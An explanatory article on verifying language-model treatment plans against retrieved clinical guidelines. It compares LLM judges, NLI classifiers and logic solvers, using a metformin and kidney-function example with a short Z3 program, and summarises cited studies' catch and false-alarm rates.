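# Checking AI treatment plans against retrieved clinical guidelines: contradiction tests and how they fail

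## How a treatment plan is checked against a guideline

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a patient's record and draft a treatment plan that proposes drugs, doses, tests, procedures and follow-up. These drafts tend to read smoothly whether or not they are safe. One safeguard is to have a program look up the relevant medical guidelines and test whether the finished plan breaks any of their rules. The component that does the testing, called the verifier, either passes the plan or flags it.

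This kind of checking predates language models. Hospital pharmacists review prescriptions before patients get the drugs, often using software that applies hand-written rules. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, worked with a hospital whose rule software had been running for over 20 years. The software found none of the errors that depended on a patient's special circumstances, such as frailty or poor kidney function, because doctors tend to record those in free text. Language models can read free text, which is much of the reason for using them to check treatment plans as well as write them.

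A guideline is a published set of recommendations for care, usually with conditions and exceptions. The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011) describes guidelines as statements with recommendations "intended to optimize patient care". The US government's eCQI Resource Center page *Clinical practice guidelines (CPG)* adds that they draw on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives.

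The rules that matter most for safety are contraindications, meaning patient conditions that make a treatment forbidden or normally inadvisable. MedlinePlus' *Contraindication*, an entry in a US government health encyclopedia, separates two kinds. An absolute contraindication rules the treatment out. For example, nobody who is pregnant should take the acne drug isotretinoin, because it can cause birth defects. A relative contraindication means the treatment is normally inadvisable, but the benefit may outweigh the risk for some patients. For example, someone on the blood thinner warfarin should not normally take aspirin, which also thins the blood. A verifier can reasonably reject a plan over an absolute contraindication, but it can at most refer a relative one to a clinician.

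The verifier has to find a rule before it can apply it. Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, collected 300 guidelines from NICE, which writes them for the UK's health service. The guidelines averaged 9,611 words, so the set runs to nearly three million words, far too many to reread for every prescription. The verifier therefore needs retrieval, which means searching a collection for the passages that bear on a case. Lewis and colleagues cut the guidelines into 10,195 passages and used a model to turn each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The search converts a query in the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The researchers also tried keyword search, which gives extra weight to rare words and so suits medical vocabulary.

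### Guidelines before the writing and after it

Retrieved text can enter the process at two points. Retrieval-augmented generation, the more common arrangement, puts the passages into the model's prompt before it writes anything. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), for example, the prompt contains guideline sections and an instruction to attach a short verbatim quotation to each clinical claim. This gives the model better material to work from, but its answer may still not follow that material.

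A system can select guidelines carefully and still not check whether the final plan follows them. *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches a patient's case to guideline conditions by formal logic, screens the matches with several specialist models, and gives the remaining guidance to a final model with instructions to include it. But "no constrained decoder, output checker, or retry loop enforces this instruction", so the final model could receive a rule against a drug and recommend the drug anyway.

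The second arrangement tests the text after the model has finished writing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had one model answer 160 cardiology questions without any guideline text. A second model then compared the individual claims in each answer with retrieved guideline passages. They separated the stages partly because, when retrieval and writing happen together, it is hard to tell afterwards which sentence is wrong, or whether the search or the writing caused the error.

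A developer can use retrieved guidelines both to write a plan and to check it. But if both stages use the same search and it misses a rule, neither the writer nor the verifier receives that rule, so the check adds little protection against a plan that breaks it.

### The metformin example

Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. In patients with badly damaged kidneys, it raises the risk of lactic acidosis, a sometimes fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood. Doctors judge kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which is roughly how many millilitres of blood the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size. The US drug regulator (FDA, 2016) required metformin labels to list an eGFR below 30 as a contraindication. This rule comes from a drug label rather than a guideline, but a verifier would treat it the same way.

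*The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (Jullien, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) includes a test item about a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and an eGFR of 25. Suppose a model's plan gives her 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. Checking this plan involves comparing three statements.

- Rule: a patient whose eGFR is below 30 does not get metformin.
- Patient facts: this patient's eGFR is 25.
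- Plan: this patient gets metformin.

Any clinician sees the problem at once, so it is easy to overlook that the contradiction arises only when all three statements are taken together. Any two of them are consistent. The plan and the rule, for example, are compatible because many people have kidneys that work well enough for them to take metformin under the rule.

| Statements | Can they all hold? | Why |
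|---|---|---|
| Rule and plan | Yes | The patient might have an eGFR of 60 |
| Rule and patient facts | Yes | She might get a different drug |
| Patient facts and plan | Yes | Without the rule, nothing forbids it |
| Rule, patient facts and plan | No | An eGFR of 25 triggers the rule, and the plan breaks it |

The test is whether the guideline's rule, the patient facts and the plan can all be true at once. If all three are written as logical formulas, a program called a solver can decide this.

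A rule is an instruction that people can break, so all three statements could be true of a real patient whose doctor made a mistake. The test works because it treats the rule as a description of a world in which everyone complies. Jullien and colleagues build this assumption into their definitions by considering only clinically plausible situations that follow the protocol.

According to the FDA, starting metformin is "not recommended" at an eGFR between 30 and 45. If the eGFR of a patient already taking it falls below 45, the FDA advises the doctor to weigh the benefits and risks of continuing. The advice for a patient at 38 therefore depends on whether the plan says "start" or "continue", and neither is prohibited outright.

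### From plan to verdict

Systems differ in their details, but a check on a finished plan has to get through roughly these five steps.

1. Split the plan into actions. "Start metformin 1,000 mg twice daily, repeat the kidney tests in three months, refer to a dietitian" becomes three items. The split has to keep the details that rules depend on, such as the dose and the word "start". It also has to keep combinations in view, since warfarin and aspirin may each look harmless alone. Zhu and colleagues divided the review of each of 100 hospital prescriptions into five questions, on indication, dosage, contraindications, special populations and interactions.

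2. Retrieve the rules that bear on each action. For metformin, the search has to return the passage about eGFR, and not just a general passage on treating diabetes. Masimov and colleagues gave their verifier the five closest passages for each claim.

3. Extract the patient facts: the diagnoses, measurements, allergies and current drugs that decide whether a rule applies. Here that means finding the 25 in the record. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, let fixed rules make the guideline decision once a model has read the record, and they warn that a rule executor is only as reliable as the patient facts it receives. A misread eGFR of 52 would lead flawless logic to the wrong answer.

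4. Judge whether rule, facts and action can hold together. A language model, a solver or a set of fixed rules can do this.

5. Pass the plan, flag it or revise it. Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DIASENTINEL*, chose the most cautious option for their diabetes screening system. Its verifier attaches warnings to a report but never changes the text, and the physician accepts or overrides each one. Masimov and colleagues instead sent refuted claims back to the writing model, for up to three rounds. That repaired most of the genuine errors, but it also created new ones: of the 49 that remained in the final answers, 17 came from the rewriting.

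### Why "neutral" is the dangerous verdict

Natural language inference (NLI) is a standard computing task in which a system judges whether one text follows from another. Jullien and colleagues define three possible verdicts. A text entails a statement if the statement is true in every situation where the text is true. It contradicts the statement if the two cannot both be true. Otherwise the verdict is neutral, because the text leaves open whether the statement is true.

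If the text is the metformin rule plus the fact that the patient's eGFR is 25, it entails "she does not get metformin" and contradicts "she gets metformin". It is neutral about "she gets insulin" because it doesn't mention insulin.

If her eGFR were 60, the verdict on "she gets metformin" would be neutral rather than entailment, because the rule only specifies who must not have the drug. Prohibitions in general can contradict a treatment but can't support one. A verifier that required entailment from them would flag nearly every plan, so its designers may be tempted to count neutral as a pass.

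A neutral verdict is reassuring if the verifier had the right rule and the right facts and found that the rule does not apply to this patient. But the verdict is also neutral if the search retrieved the wrong passage or if nobody supplied the patient's eGFR. Without the eGFR, neutral is even the correct verdict, since "give metformin" and "contraindicated below 30" are compatible on their own. If every neutral verdict counts as a pass, all of these cases are recorded as "no contradiction found", and nobody has a reason to look again.

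Some working systems pass claims they have not verified. The verifier in Masimov and colleagues' study labelled each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and the pipeline acted only on the refuted ones. The verifier automatically labelled any claim about the individual patient unverifiable, on the reasoning that a general guideline cannot confirm a patient's data. A sentence like "this patient can start metformin" would therefore pass without a check against the guideline. Shueh and colleagues gave their judge 20 claims that the accompanying guideline passage did not support. It let four through, three of them because it answered "uncertain" and the software turned that into a pass. The test was small and synthetic, but those three errors clearly came from a line of program logic rather than the model's reading.

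Other designers handle unknown facts differently. Zhu and colleagues' system reports an "information gap" when a rule depends on a fact missing from the record. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) check the replies of mental-health chatbots and give any undetermined fact its more cautious value, so an uncertain sign of crisis counts as a crisis. Both policies make the failure visible, but they also cause more interruptions, many of them for plans that were fine.

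### Counting the errors

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. A miss is an unsafe plan that it passes. A false alarm is an acceptable plan that it flags. (A plan may also leave out something the patient needs, and a search for contradictions is poorly suited to noticing that.)

Zhu and colleagues' results show how the two trade off, counted by review question instead of by whole plan. Their 100 prescriptions gave 500 questions, and the reference review found a real problem in 37 of them. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages.

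| Reviewer | Problems caught | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| Hospital's rule software | 25 | 12 | 23 |
| Zhu and colleagues' system | 26 | 11 | 9 |

The new system caught only one more problem than the old software. Its main advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms, which matters a lot in practice because pharmacists who see too many pointless warnings start to ignore the good ones. The comparison probably overstates the system's performance somewhat. The same pharmacist produced the reference answers using the system's own knowledge base, so a rule missing from that knowledge base could easily be missing from the answers too.

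A "miss rate" can be a percentage of the real problems or of the questions the system passed. The system missed 11 of 37 real problems, or 30%, but those 11 were only 2.4% of the 465 questions it passed. Because most prescriptions are fine, a verifier that passed everything would be wrong on only 7.4% of what it passed, while catching no problems. Masimov and colleagues report a similar contrast. They estimate that 3.2% of the claims their verifier accepted were wrong, but a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the errors they had confirmed.

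Catch rates come out low partly because the steps depend on each other. To catch the metformin error, the verifier needs the rule, the eGFR and the right judgement, and losing any one of them loses the catch. Suppose each of these three steps succeeds 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of catching a violation is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from a study. The assumption that the steps fail independently is probably too simple, since a badly written record might make every step fail. The check would catch 90% of violations if all three steps failed on the same 10% of cases, and 70% if their failures never overlapped. If the steps did fail independently, each would have to succeed about 98.3% of the time for the check to catch 95% of violations.

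Repeating the check can catch some of the missed errors. When Masimov and colleagues pooled the flags from three runs of the same pipeline, the catch rate rose to between 71% and 80%, about what three independent tries would give. This overstates the true catch rate, because their list of confirmed errors came only from answers that the pipeline had flagged at least once. Repetition also doesn't fix systematic faults. If a rule is not in the collection, every search will miss it.

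One false alarm is enough to flag a whole plan, so the risk of wrongly flagging an acceptable plan grows with the number of actions in it. If a plan has ten acceptable actions and the verifier has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

There are three main positions on who or what should judge whether a plan contradicts a guideline. The first is to use a language model, as Masimov and colleagues did, since a model can read guidelines and records in their original form. The second is to translate the rules into logic and use a solver to make the judgement. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) uses this method to find conflicting guideline recommendations, and *Neurosymbolic Clinical Trial Matching via LLM-Driven Abduction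 and Logical Verification* (2026) uses it to test whether a patient meets a trial's entry criteria. The third is that clinicians should settle the rules and keep the final decision. Lyu and colleagues come close to this. In their system, two trainee clinical psychologists finalised four safety checks, a language model answers factual questions about each conversation, and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The positions differ on whether the search finds the rule that forbids the plan, whether a model recognises a contradiction when given the rule, whether patient facts and rules keep their meaning when translated into a form a program can use, and how strongly passing the check implies that a plan is safe.

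## The case for letting a language model judge the contradiction

Guidelines and much of a patient's record are written in prose, which a language model can read directly. For people who want a model to judge the contradiction, the main attraction is that nobody has to turn hundreds of guidelines into formal rules or keep those rules up to date.

Keeping hand-written rules current is a burden because guidelines change. *SentryLine* (Kumar, Najpande and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering system for the guidelines of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which the society updates on a rolling schedule. It notes that a 2019 revision changed the threshold for chemotherapy for many breast cancer patients. A hand-written rule from 2016 would keep giving the old answer until somebody edited it. With a verifier that retrieves guideline text, someone only has to add the new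 document to the collection and remove or label the old one, since the search may otherwise return both.

Models are also fast, and on some reading tasks they agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a test in which Croxford and colleagues had a model grade summaries of patient records. The model took 22 seconds per summary, against about ten minutes for a physician, and its scores were close to the physicians'. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, several models voted on whether discharge summaries contained the facts that clinicians had marked as important. The vote matched the majority of a seven-physician panel with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.)

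The case for a language-model verifier rests on the assumption that checking a treatment plan against a guideline is like other tasks that compare one text with another.

### Working claim by claim

Most of these verifiers first split a text into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "She has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease" becomes two claims, because a single verdict on the sentence would be ambiguous if only one half were true.

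Treatment plans are hard to test for contradiction because they consist largely of instructions, which are neither true nor false. The model has to reword "Start metformin" as "this patient gets metformin" before anything can contradict it. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting hospital summaries into sentences with having a language model extract single claims. In summaries written by clinicians, 19.8% of the sentences were not statements that could be true or false, against 0.4% of the extracted claims. Some of the unusable sentences were fragments, and others were instructions about what to do next.

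The rewording can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray, CT scans and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions the tests had found no sign of. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

Next, the verifier searches for evidence on each claim. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) gave their judge seven guideline passages per claim. A fresh search for every claim worked better than reusing the passages used to write the answer. A likely reason is that the writer can add claims from memory on topics the first search didn't cover.

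The judge then gives each claim a verdict. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) tells its judge to use only the retrieved passages and to answer "entail" if at least one passage explicitly supports the claim, "contradict" if at least one explicitly states the opposite, and "neutral" otherwise.

Finally, the system combines the verdicts. Ji and colleagues report the share of claims that the evidence entails and the share that it contradicts. These shares are useful for comparing the models that write the answers, but they are a poor way to judge a single plan. A plan with nine sound actions and one lethal one would score 90%. Flagging the plan if any action breaks a rule makes more sense for safety.

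### Trained classifiers and prompted judges

Two kinds of model can give the verdict. An NLI classifier is usually a fairly small model trained on thousands of labelled pairs of texts. It takes a claim and a piece of evidence and returns a probability for each of the three verdicts. A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model that gets the same two texts with written instructions, and it can explain its answer.

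A trained classifier can be more accurate than a prompted language model on the kind of text it was trained on. In *VerifAI*, Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues (2026) trained one on about a thousand pairs of scientific claims and research abstracts. On 122 further pairs from the same collection, it was 89% accurate, compared with 80% to 81% for three prompted GPT-4 models, which are now several generations old. But its accuracy fell to about 50% on a collection of health claims about COVID-19. A hospital's treatment plans would also differ from the text it was trained on.

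Classifiers are also cheaper, but the saving on one treatment plan is trivial next to the cost of a pharmacist's time. Ji and colleagues trained three medical models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts. Together the three took 0.3 seconds and cost $0.0004 per claim, while GPT-4.1 took 2.1 seconds and cost $0.02. The difference matters to a researcher checking a million claims, but for a plan with ten actions it is about 20 cents.

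The three models were also worst at imitating GPT-4.1 on contradictions, which matter most for a safety check. They matched its verdict on 87.4% of claims, but most of those were neutral. On contradictions, their F1 score, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of flags that were correct, was only 41.3 out of 100.

A prompted judge is easier to adjust. Vladika and colleagues changed theirs just by adding worked examples to the prompt. With no examples, it caught 44% of the wrong claims, and 95% of its flags were correct. With four examples, it caught 78%, but only 61% of its flags were correct. They chose four examples because a later step could discard a false alarm, but nothing would recover a missed error. A hospital could adjust its judge the same way, without training a model.

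### Checking text against the patient's own record

The largest clinical test in this group is Chung and colleagues' study of VeriFact, which compares a summary of a hospital stay with the rest of the patient's notes. The study used 100 patients from a public database of intensive-care records. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by a language model, and the summaries contained 13,290 sentences and claims in total. Three clinicians labelled every item as supported by the record, not supported or not addressed. The labelling took 1,618 hours. Majority vote settled most labels, and further physicians resolved the rest.

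VeriFact's judge was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers. These are VeriFact's best results on the summaries written by a language model.

| Agreement | Sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact with the settled labels | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| One clinician with another | 84.7% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact probably exceeds the average clinician at this task. The comparison favors VeriFact because voting removed much of the individual clinicians' error from the settled labels. If two clinicians each matched the settled labels on 94% of claims and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other only about 88.5% of the time, the figure in the table. The same calculation for sentences gives about 92%. On this estimate, VeriFact was level with a typical clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on single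 claims, which is still impressive for a program.

VeriFact was weakest at distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". It tended to answer "not supported" where clinicians chose "not addressed", and one of its best configurations never answered "not addressed" for the model-written summaries. Clinicians also had trouble with this distinction. When at least one of the three had chosen "not supported", they agreed only 31% to 34% of the time, though the figure is low partly because this selects items with a dissenting vote.

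Mistaking "unmentioned" for "contradicted" does little harm when a verifier checks a summary of past events, since a clinician should look at the statement in either case. But a treatment plan is full of new actions that aren't in the record, so a verifier that made this mistake would flag much of an ordinary plan.

### Checking answers against medical literature

MedRAGChecker compares answers to medical questions with retrieved research abstracts. Ji and colleagues illustrate a serious failure with the claim that doctors recommend aspirin for fever in children with viral infections. In these children, aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages the brain and liver. The retrieved text said that aspirin reduces fever, but it also mentioned Reye's syndrome and advised against the drug. The classifier gave a 93% probability that this text entailed the claim. It had apparently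 matched "aspirin" and "fever" and given too little weight to the warning.

Their remedy is a second check against a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "aspirin – adverse event – Reye's syndrome". If the classifier's output has high confidence that the text supports a claim, but the graph gives the claim very little support, the system lowers the score, which reverses the verdict in the aspirin example.

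But the graph has to be fairly complete. A graph covering 62.7% of the pairs of medical terms in the claims raised the share of claims marked as contradicted from 29.2% to 34.2%. Ji and colleagues attribute the increase to false contradictions on claims the graph did not cover. A graph with 94.2% coverage lowered the share to 25.2%. Ji and colleagues also report that human annotators agreed with the combined verdict on 69.8% of the claims where the two methods disagreed, and with the text-only verdict on 63.4%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both describe claims on which the verdicts conflict, and the size of the improvement is unclear.

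A more basic problem is that two capable judges can read the same passages differently. Ji and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o the same pairs of claims and evidence.

| Question set | Where the questions come from | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | Titles of research articles | 96.2% | 0.84 |
| MedQuAD | US government health websites | 91.9% | 0.74 |
| LiveQA | Questions from the public to a US medical library | 68.9% | 0.53 |
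| MedRedQA | Posts on a Reddit forum where clinicians answer | 32.1% | 0.13 |

On MedRedQA, the two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, agreed barely more than chance would predict. GPT-4.1 marked 48% of one answering model's claims as contradicted, while GPT-4o marked 5.6%. A single-judge estimate of how often that model contradicts the literature would therefore depend mostly on which judge was used.

The Reddit questions are long and personal, with a median of 167 words compared with 15 for PubMedQA, and research abstracts seldom address one person's situation directly. A treatment plan is more like these questions than like the title of a research article. Newer models may agree with each other more often, but two judges can agree and both be wrong, so a developer still needs clinicians' labels.

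### Checking text against guidelines

DIASENTINEL, the diabetes screening system from Shueh and colleagues, leaves as little of the checking as possible to the language model. Four fixed checks compare the report with the calculated risk score, the values in the record, the trends over the past year and the list of retrieved sources. In a small test, these checks caught all 12 planted errors and flagged none of 12 clean cases. The language model then judges only whether a guideline passage supports each recommendation, a question that is hard to express as a fixed check.

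That judge passed the four unsupported claims mentioned earlier, but it raised no false alarms on 20 supported claims and gave the same verdicts in three repeated runs. If "uncertain" had counted as a flag, the judge would have caught 19 of the 20 unsupported claims instead of 16. That change might also have produced false alarms, because any supported claims rated "uncertain" had been counted as passes. Shueh and colleagues keep the system from prescribing specific drugs or doses, so the test could not show whether the judge would flag a contraindicated drug.

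SentryLine, from Kumar and colleagues, checks answers about cancer care in three ways. One check compares every claim with the retrieved passages and ignores the answer's own citations, so that a convincing but false citation cannot make an unsupported claim pass. Another opens each cited page to see whether it contains the claim. A third looks for outdated advice and must quote the newer passage word for word before flagging anything, which stops the model from relying on its memory of old guidelines.

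Two clinicians wrote or corrected reference answers to 315 test questions about breast and prostate cancer, and a separate language model graded the system's answers against them. Kumar and colleagues then switched off the checks one at a time. The table gives the share of wrong answers when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers.

| Type of question | All checks on | Without the factual check | Without the outdated-advice check |
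|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 2.6% | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| Current against outdated advice | 9.3% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Written for patients | 5.6% | 4.2% | 26.4% |

The benefits are uneven. Judging by the percentages, there were only 39 factual questions, so the rise from 2.6% to 10.3% is a change from one wrong answer to four. With Llama 3.3 as the writer, removing the factual check left the share of wrong answers to these questions unchanged at 7.7%, although the share of fully correct answers fell from 53.8% to 48.7%. Answers to the questions about outdated advice were slightly better without the check designed for them. The large effect was on answers for patients, where wrong answers rose from four to 19 of 72. Kumar and colleagues also found that the model grading the experiment gave the same grade as experts 91.7% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often SentryLine's own checks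 are right.

Vladika and colleagues did measure the checks themselves, and their study comes closest to testing a treatment plan. Their system splits answers about cancer treatment into claims, then GPT-4o checks each claim against guideline passages and marks it true or false. The test material included 40 real cases from a hospital tumour board, a meeting at which specialists agree on a patient's treatment. GPT-4o also treats the description of the patient as evidence, so it doesn't reject "the patient is 71" because no guideline contains that fact.

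On the tumour-board cases, the judge caught 46% of the wrong claims and wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct ones. On two other test sets, it caught 47% and 52% of the wrong claims. The 78% mentioned earlier came from the questions that the researchers had used to tune the prompt. Correcting the flagged claims improved half of the tumour-board answers and made 7.5% of them worse. This is a good result for improving answers, but the judge is a weak safety barrier because it missed more than half of the wrong claims in the tumour-board cases.

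### Scoring the reasoning step by step

When a model writes out its reasoning, a verifier can check that reasoning as well as the final plan. A right answer can rest on a bad step, and the same step may harm the next patient. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model invents a blood test result in its reasoning and still reaches the correct diagnosis.

A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning between 0 and 1. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built one by collecting nearly 12,000 medical exam questions and having a model write 16 chains of reasoning for each. They then gave a large language model the correct answer, along with retrieved guideline passages and other medical texts, and had it mark every step in a selection of the chains right or wrong. The training data cost less than $20. They trained a smaller model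 to predict the marks. An earlier method marked a step by whether continuing from it led to the correct answer, which penalises a sound step if the reasoning goes wrong later.

The lowest step score becomes the score of the whole chain:

chain score = min(step 1, step 2, …, step K)

If four steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.97, the chain gets the lowest score, 0.40, even though the average is 0.83. Taking the minimum suits safety work because a single serious error, such as a contraindicated drug, should be enough to flag a plan.

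Yun and colleagues used the scores to choose among as many as 64 chains per question. This raised the accuracy of the models they tested by up to 13.5 percentage points, and models with 8 billion parameters reached 80.35% on MedQA, a standard set of exam questions. The gains show that the scorer helps to pick correct exam answers, but they don't measure how often it detects a dangerous step.

Zheng and colleagues tested scorers on that kind of error. They used language models to plant 14 types of error in sound reasoning, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions. Its overall score balances finding wrong steps against accepting correct ones.

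| Scorer | Overall score | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | 39.0 | 85.7% |
| Med-PRM, as released | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues' trained scorer | 86.6 | 75.7% |

QwQ-32B had the highest catch rate of the four because it objected to almost everything, and it accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps. Med-PRM also raised frequent false alarms.

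Zheng and colleagues' scorer did best overall, partly because it was trained on the same kinds of planted error that appear in the test. It caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers, but only 68.8% of those with a missed safety check and 53.4% of those with a missing prerequisite. Those last two errors are planted by deleting something, so the scorer has to detect that something is missing. Adding training examples with missed safety checks raised the catch rate for that error by about 20 percentage points, while the share of sound chains wrongly flagged rose by 1.6 points.

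### Why a supported claim can still break a rule

Most of these systems test whether a text supports a claim. A plan check has to test whether an action breaks a rule for this patient, and the two tests can give different results.

A passage that recommends metformin for type 2 diabetes supports giving it to the woman with an eGFR of 25, so a support check could pass a dangerous plan even though the passage it relies on is sound. The check could also reject an action that breaks no rule, such as a blood test in ten weeks when no guideline mentions that interval.

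The judge's answer also depends on how its instructions are worded. Ji and colleagues' judge may use only the passages, and it may answer "contradict" only if a passage explicitly states the opposite of the claim. A judge that followed these instructions perfectly would have to answer "neutral" when given the metformin rule and the claim "this patient gets metformin", because the woman's eGFR is in her record and not in the passages.

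Most of the systems also lack either guidelines or the patient's record. VeriFact has the record but no guidelines, while MedRAGChecker and SentryLine have published texts but no record. Vladika and colleagues' judge has guideline passages and a description of the patient, but it marks individual claims true or false, and its errors include plain factual mistakes as well as unsuitable treatments.

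This limits how far these studies apply to plan checks. Their findings on cost, speed and splitting text into claims should still hold. The failures they report probably carry over too, since a judge that misses a warning in a single passage is unlikely to do better when it must combine the warning with a laboratory value. The successes carry over less well. VeriFact's 92.7% comes from summaries in which the record supported most of the statements, so a judge could score well there and still be poor at spotting a broken rule.

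A good argument for using a language model as the judge is that a developer can put the rule, the patient facts and the proposed action into one prompt and ask whether all three can hold together. A trained classifier would probably need new labelled examples for this, whereas a prompted model needs only new instructions. To find out how well the model does this, researchers would need to test it on plans with known violations and on similar plans that are acceptable. They would have to supply the correct rule and patient facts, so that search failures are not mistaken for failures of judgement. They would also need to count misses and false alarms separately.

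## The case for turning guidelines into logic and using a solver

A language model given the right rule and patient facts still has to interpret them, and two models can interpret the same text differently, as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did on the Reddit questions. People who prefer a solver want the last step of the check to involve no interpretation. Once someone has written the rule, the patient facts and the plan as formulas, the solver calculates whether they can all be true at once.

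For rules as simple as most contraindications, the solver finds every conflict that follows from the formulas and reports no others. It gives the same answer each time it runs, and a clinician who doubts that answer can look up the rule responsible. None of this helps if the formulas misstate the guideline or the facts about the patient, so much of the argument about solvers is about formalisation, the translation of ordinary language into logic or code.

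### The metformin check, line by line

This short Python program passes formulas to Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, to test the plan to give metformin to the woman with an eGFR of 25.

```
from z3 import *

eGFR = Real("eGFR")
metformin = Bool("metformin")

s = Solver()
s.add(Implies(eGFR < 30, Not(metformin)))   # rule
s.add(eGFR == 25)                           # patient facts
s.add(metformin)                            # plan
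print(s.check())                            # prints: unsat
```

After the import, two lines set up the unknowns. The eGFR can be any number, and "metformin" is either true (she gets the drug) or false (she doesn't). The next line creates an empty solver.

The rule line means "if the eGFR is below 30, then no metformin". An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so this rule excludes only a patient with an eGFR below 30 who gets metformin. In the next two lines, her eGFR is 25 and she gets metformin.

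The last line checks whether any values of the two unknowns make all three statements true. The patient facts set eGFR to 25. Since 25 is below 30, the rule requires "metformin" to be false, but the plan requires it to be true. It can't be both, so Z3 prints "unsat" (unsatisfiable) and the verifier flags the plan.

If the eGFR is 45 instead, the condition "45 is below 30" is false, so the rule excludes nothing. Setting "metformin" to true satisfies all three lines, and Z3 prints "sat".

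This result means only that the plan doesn't break the one rule in the program. Anyone who adds the FDA's advice against starting metformin at an eGFR "between 30 and 45" has to decide whether 45 itself counts, an ambiguity that someone reading the advice could overlook. The condition "eGFR < 45" would let this patient start the drug, while "eGFR <= 45" would flag her plan.

If the eGFR line is missing, Z3 can assign any value that avoids a conflict, such as 60, and the plan passes. Fan and colleagues account for missing facts by evaluating guideline conditions under "open-world uncertainty", so a missing fact doesn't count as false.

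With hundreds of rules loaded, Z3 can also return a set of statements that can't all be true. For this patient, it would return the metformin rule, her eGFR and the plan, which are all a pharmacist needs to check the result.

### Three verdicts from two checks

A solver can also produce the same labels as natural language inference. The program loads the rules and patient facts, then tests them once with a claim and once with the claim's negation.

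| With the claim | With its opposite | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | Contradiction |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Entailment |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Neutral |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The rules and facts already conflict |

The test labels the metformin plan a contradiction at an eGFR of 25 and neutral at 45. If the rules and facts already conflict, every plan fails, even a harmless one, so a verifier should check the rules and facts for conflicts before adding the plan.

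In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) used the test for entailment on AI-written chest X-ray reports. Each report has one section on what the image shows and another with the diagnosis. A language model turned the first section into a list of findings, each marked present or absent. Z3 combined this list with diagnostic rules that GPT-5.2 had drafted and clinicians had corrected. If the findings, the rules and "the patient does not have this diagnosis" could not all be true, the findings proved the diagnosis under those rules.

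Removing the unproved diagnoses raised the share of diagnoses that were correct for all seven AI systems on both sets of labelled X-rays, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points. But the share of true diagnoses that the systems found fell by 1 to 9 points.

Singh and colleagues say their guarantees hold only if the translation and the rules are correct. Experts in formal verification checked 100 of the translations and found no mistakes, but the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Translating a guideline is also harder than marking findings present or absent, because guideline recommendations have thresholds, exceptions and different degrees of strength.

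### Writing the rules by hand

Medicine had executable rules long before language models. In 1989, experts from universities, government and industry met at Arden, a Columbia University retreat centre, to design a shared language for them. The language, Arden Syntax, became an official standard in 1992 (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018, *Evolution of the Arden Syntax*). Each rule is a small module with separate slots for the event that triggers it, the patient data it needs, the logic and the action, which is usually a message to a clinician.

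The designers made the language resemble English so that clinicians could write and check the rules themselves, but hospitals hired programmers to do it. The programmers asked for loops, more complex data structures and other features of ordinary programming languages, which made the rules harder for clinicians to read.

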